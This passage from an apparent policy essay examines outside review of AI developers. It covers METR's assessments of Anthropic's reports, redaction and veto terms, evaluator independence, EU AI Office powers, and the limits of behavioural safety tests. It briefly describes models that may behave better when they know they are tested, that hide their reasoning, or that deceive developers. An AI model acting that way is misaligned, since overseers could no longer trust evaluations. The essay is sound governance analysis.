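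The redactions had mattered much less in March. METR had read all five passages that Anthropic removed from its public sabotage report, and thought publishing them would hurt the company without telling the public much. Anthropic may have had more to protect in November, because a method for speeding up AI research is valuable to competitors. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

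METR's work may have improved what Anthropic disclosed to investors. In an amended filing on November 2, Anthropic told them that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR had finished gathering evidence on October 29, and Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment before it was published on November 5. Anthropic therefore probably knew METR's conclusion when it amended the filing, although its lawyers had their own reasons to keep the filing accurate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

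### Which problems took an expert to find

METR had both expertise and access, but many of its findings depended mainly on one or the other:

| What METR found | What access it needed | How much expertise it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sounded surer in public than in private that the factor was below 2 | Both versions of the report | Very little |
| Anthropic misreported one employee's survey answer | Private correspondence | Very little |
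| The survey could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance | The survey questions | Some knowledge of surveys |
| AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it | The public report | A good understanding of AI research |
| The model might behave better when it knows it is being tested | Mostly public material | A good understanding of how models behave |

The two findings most embarrassing for Anthropic required the least expertise. A careful lawyer at the California Attorney General's office could have made both with the same documents and no help from technical staff, but the state lacks access to them.

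Still, expertise helps a reader decide which documents to ask for. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the sabotage report alone, and some of the answers led METR to drop objections or treat them as less serious. A reader without METR's expertise might have overlooked real problems and spent time on objections that Anthropic could easily answer.

### A reviewer that Anthropic chose

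Anthropic chose METR, and the two organisations agreed on what METR could see and publish. The terms have varied:

- **May:** Anthropic could veto the review of its February report or redact parts of it. It did neither.
- **September:** METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR (2026) discloses that it worked without pay, had ten business days to test the model's abilities, and let Anthropic edit the summary before METR approved the final text.
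- **October:** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic again had a veto and the right to redact, and used neither.
- **November:** METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public.

METR had said in May that it wanted to move away from vetoes. A veto can do harm even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism so the company will let them publish. Outsiders also might not learn about a review that a company blocked. In New York, several employers paid for bias audits and then declined to post them.

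Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access like that of employees. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, he compared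 them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove their supervisors.

METR's criticism of Anthropic is the best evidence that it is not captive, because a captive reviewer would have been unlikely to write that a risk report did not support its own conclusion. But METR still relies on developers for access to unreleased models and internal data, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them even when it works without pay. After an earlier pilot review for Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game them.

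### What Europe's AI Office can demand

The European Union has given a government body a legal right to the evidence Anthropic voluntarily shares with METR. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

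Developers can show compliance with the act by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and demonstrate its compliance in another way.

Under the code, the AI Office sees much more than the public does:

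| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Report on each new model | The full text, including why the developer considers the risk acceptable and random samples from its tests | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious incident report | A first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |

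The random samples are a particularly good idea. If a developer reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, a specialist can read some of those requests and judge whether they were a serious test. SB 53 does not entitle anyone in California to see the requests.

Under the code, developers should also have qualified outsiders test their riskier models. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked early enough for a suitable evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is realistic because there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer that does not want to find one may not look very hard.

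The AI Office's strongest powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for access to the source code. The Commission can order a developer to add safeguards or to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53.

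In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. They included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists, and their work went well beyond supervising the most capable models. METR says on its website that it gives the office technical assistance. It also belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. This lets several governments use the same scarce expertise, but anything METR overlooks, or any conflict of interest it has, could affect them all.

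The AI Office has had its full powers for four months, while METR spent more than two months on one question at one company. The office may not use those powers. The American car safety regulator could inspect carmakers' records but never did so for its early-warning data. Because the code keeps so much confidential, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the AI Office had understood what it received. Europe has done more than California to get evidence to experts, but less to let the public check the experts' work.

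### Whether the tests can support the claims

Expert reviewers may not help much if the underlying tests are inadequate. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that current tests cannot support the safety claims developers make, whoever reads the results.

Most safety tests are behavioural, meaning that testers give a model a task and watch what it does. These tests can show that a model behaved well in the situations they covered, but the public needs to know how it will behave in untested situations, including ones where it could do real damage without being caught. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which was one of METR's two main worries about Opus 4.6.

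Tests of a model's abilities have a similar problem, because the results depend on how hard the testers tried. METR complained that when Anthropic tested how well Opus 4.6 could hide its reasoning, it didn't use the strongest methods, such as training the model to do so.

Cotra largely accepts this objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writing that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. It is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on safety tests. Cotra therefore thinks outside evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Other developers could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could judge both the evidence and the evaluators, so a company would gain less by hiring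 a friendly evaluator.

This is a good reply, but it depends on companies allowing the evidence to be made public. Six weeks after Cotra's essay appeared, METR published its assessment of Anthropic with most of the best evidence missing.

Reviewers can also be useful without proving that a model is safe, since finding a flaw in a safety argument is often easier than building a sound one. METR could not establish how Opus 4.6 would behave in every situation, but it could show that a survey of 16 people did not support Anthropic's claim. METR also wanted Anthropic to make more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. If a developer named ten tasks that its model could not do, outsiders could try to get it to do them, and one success would show that the developer had underestimated the model.

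This only works for some claims. A failed prediction about a coding task is easy to spot, but nobody can safely wait to find out whether a model will deceive its developer when the stakes are high enough. For such claims, an honest reviewer may have to report that the evidence is insufficient. The government would then have to decide whether the company may go ahead anyway, and SB 53 gives it no power to make that decision.

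### Attaching a reviewer to the disclosure

Proposals for outside review often combine compliance auditing, which checks whether the developer did what it promised, with risk assessment, which judges whether the developer's precautions and evidence are good enough.

The audit clause that legislators dropped from SB 53 would have had auditors check whether a developer complied with its own safety protocol. An auditor with access to internal records could have helped settle the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without a promised safeguard. But a developer could have passed the audit by following a weak protocol.

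METR has mostly judged Anthropic's arguments about risk. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR says it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, so a clean review does not mean that Anthropic kept its promises. A law that required only one kind of review would miss what the other kind checks, and an auditor who is good at checking records may be poor at judging whether a test was hard enough.

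Lawmakers could improve either kind of review without waiting for better science:

- **Choice of reviewer.** The state could assign one from an approved list, instead of making review optional as SB 813 does.
- **No veto.** A developer could correct errors and propose redactions, but not block publication.
- **An unredacted copy for the government.** Officials could then judge whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid bad news. METR already did something like this when it assessed the five redactions in the sabotage report.
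- **Publication alongside the disclosure.** Someone who reads a developer's conclusion that a risk is very low should find the reviewer's objections in the same place.

Companies would have some reason to worry that an unredacted copy creates one more place from which secrets could leak. But the European code already requires developers to send full documents to the AI Office. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the November assessment. Congress would have to find people who could understand what it received, but it would not need a new law.

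The federal government has so far relied on promises. In September, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards those controls must meet.
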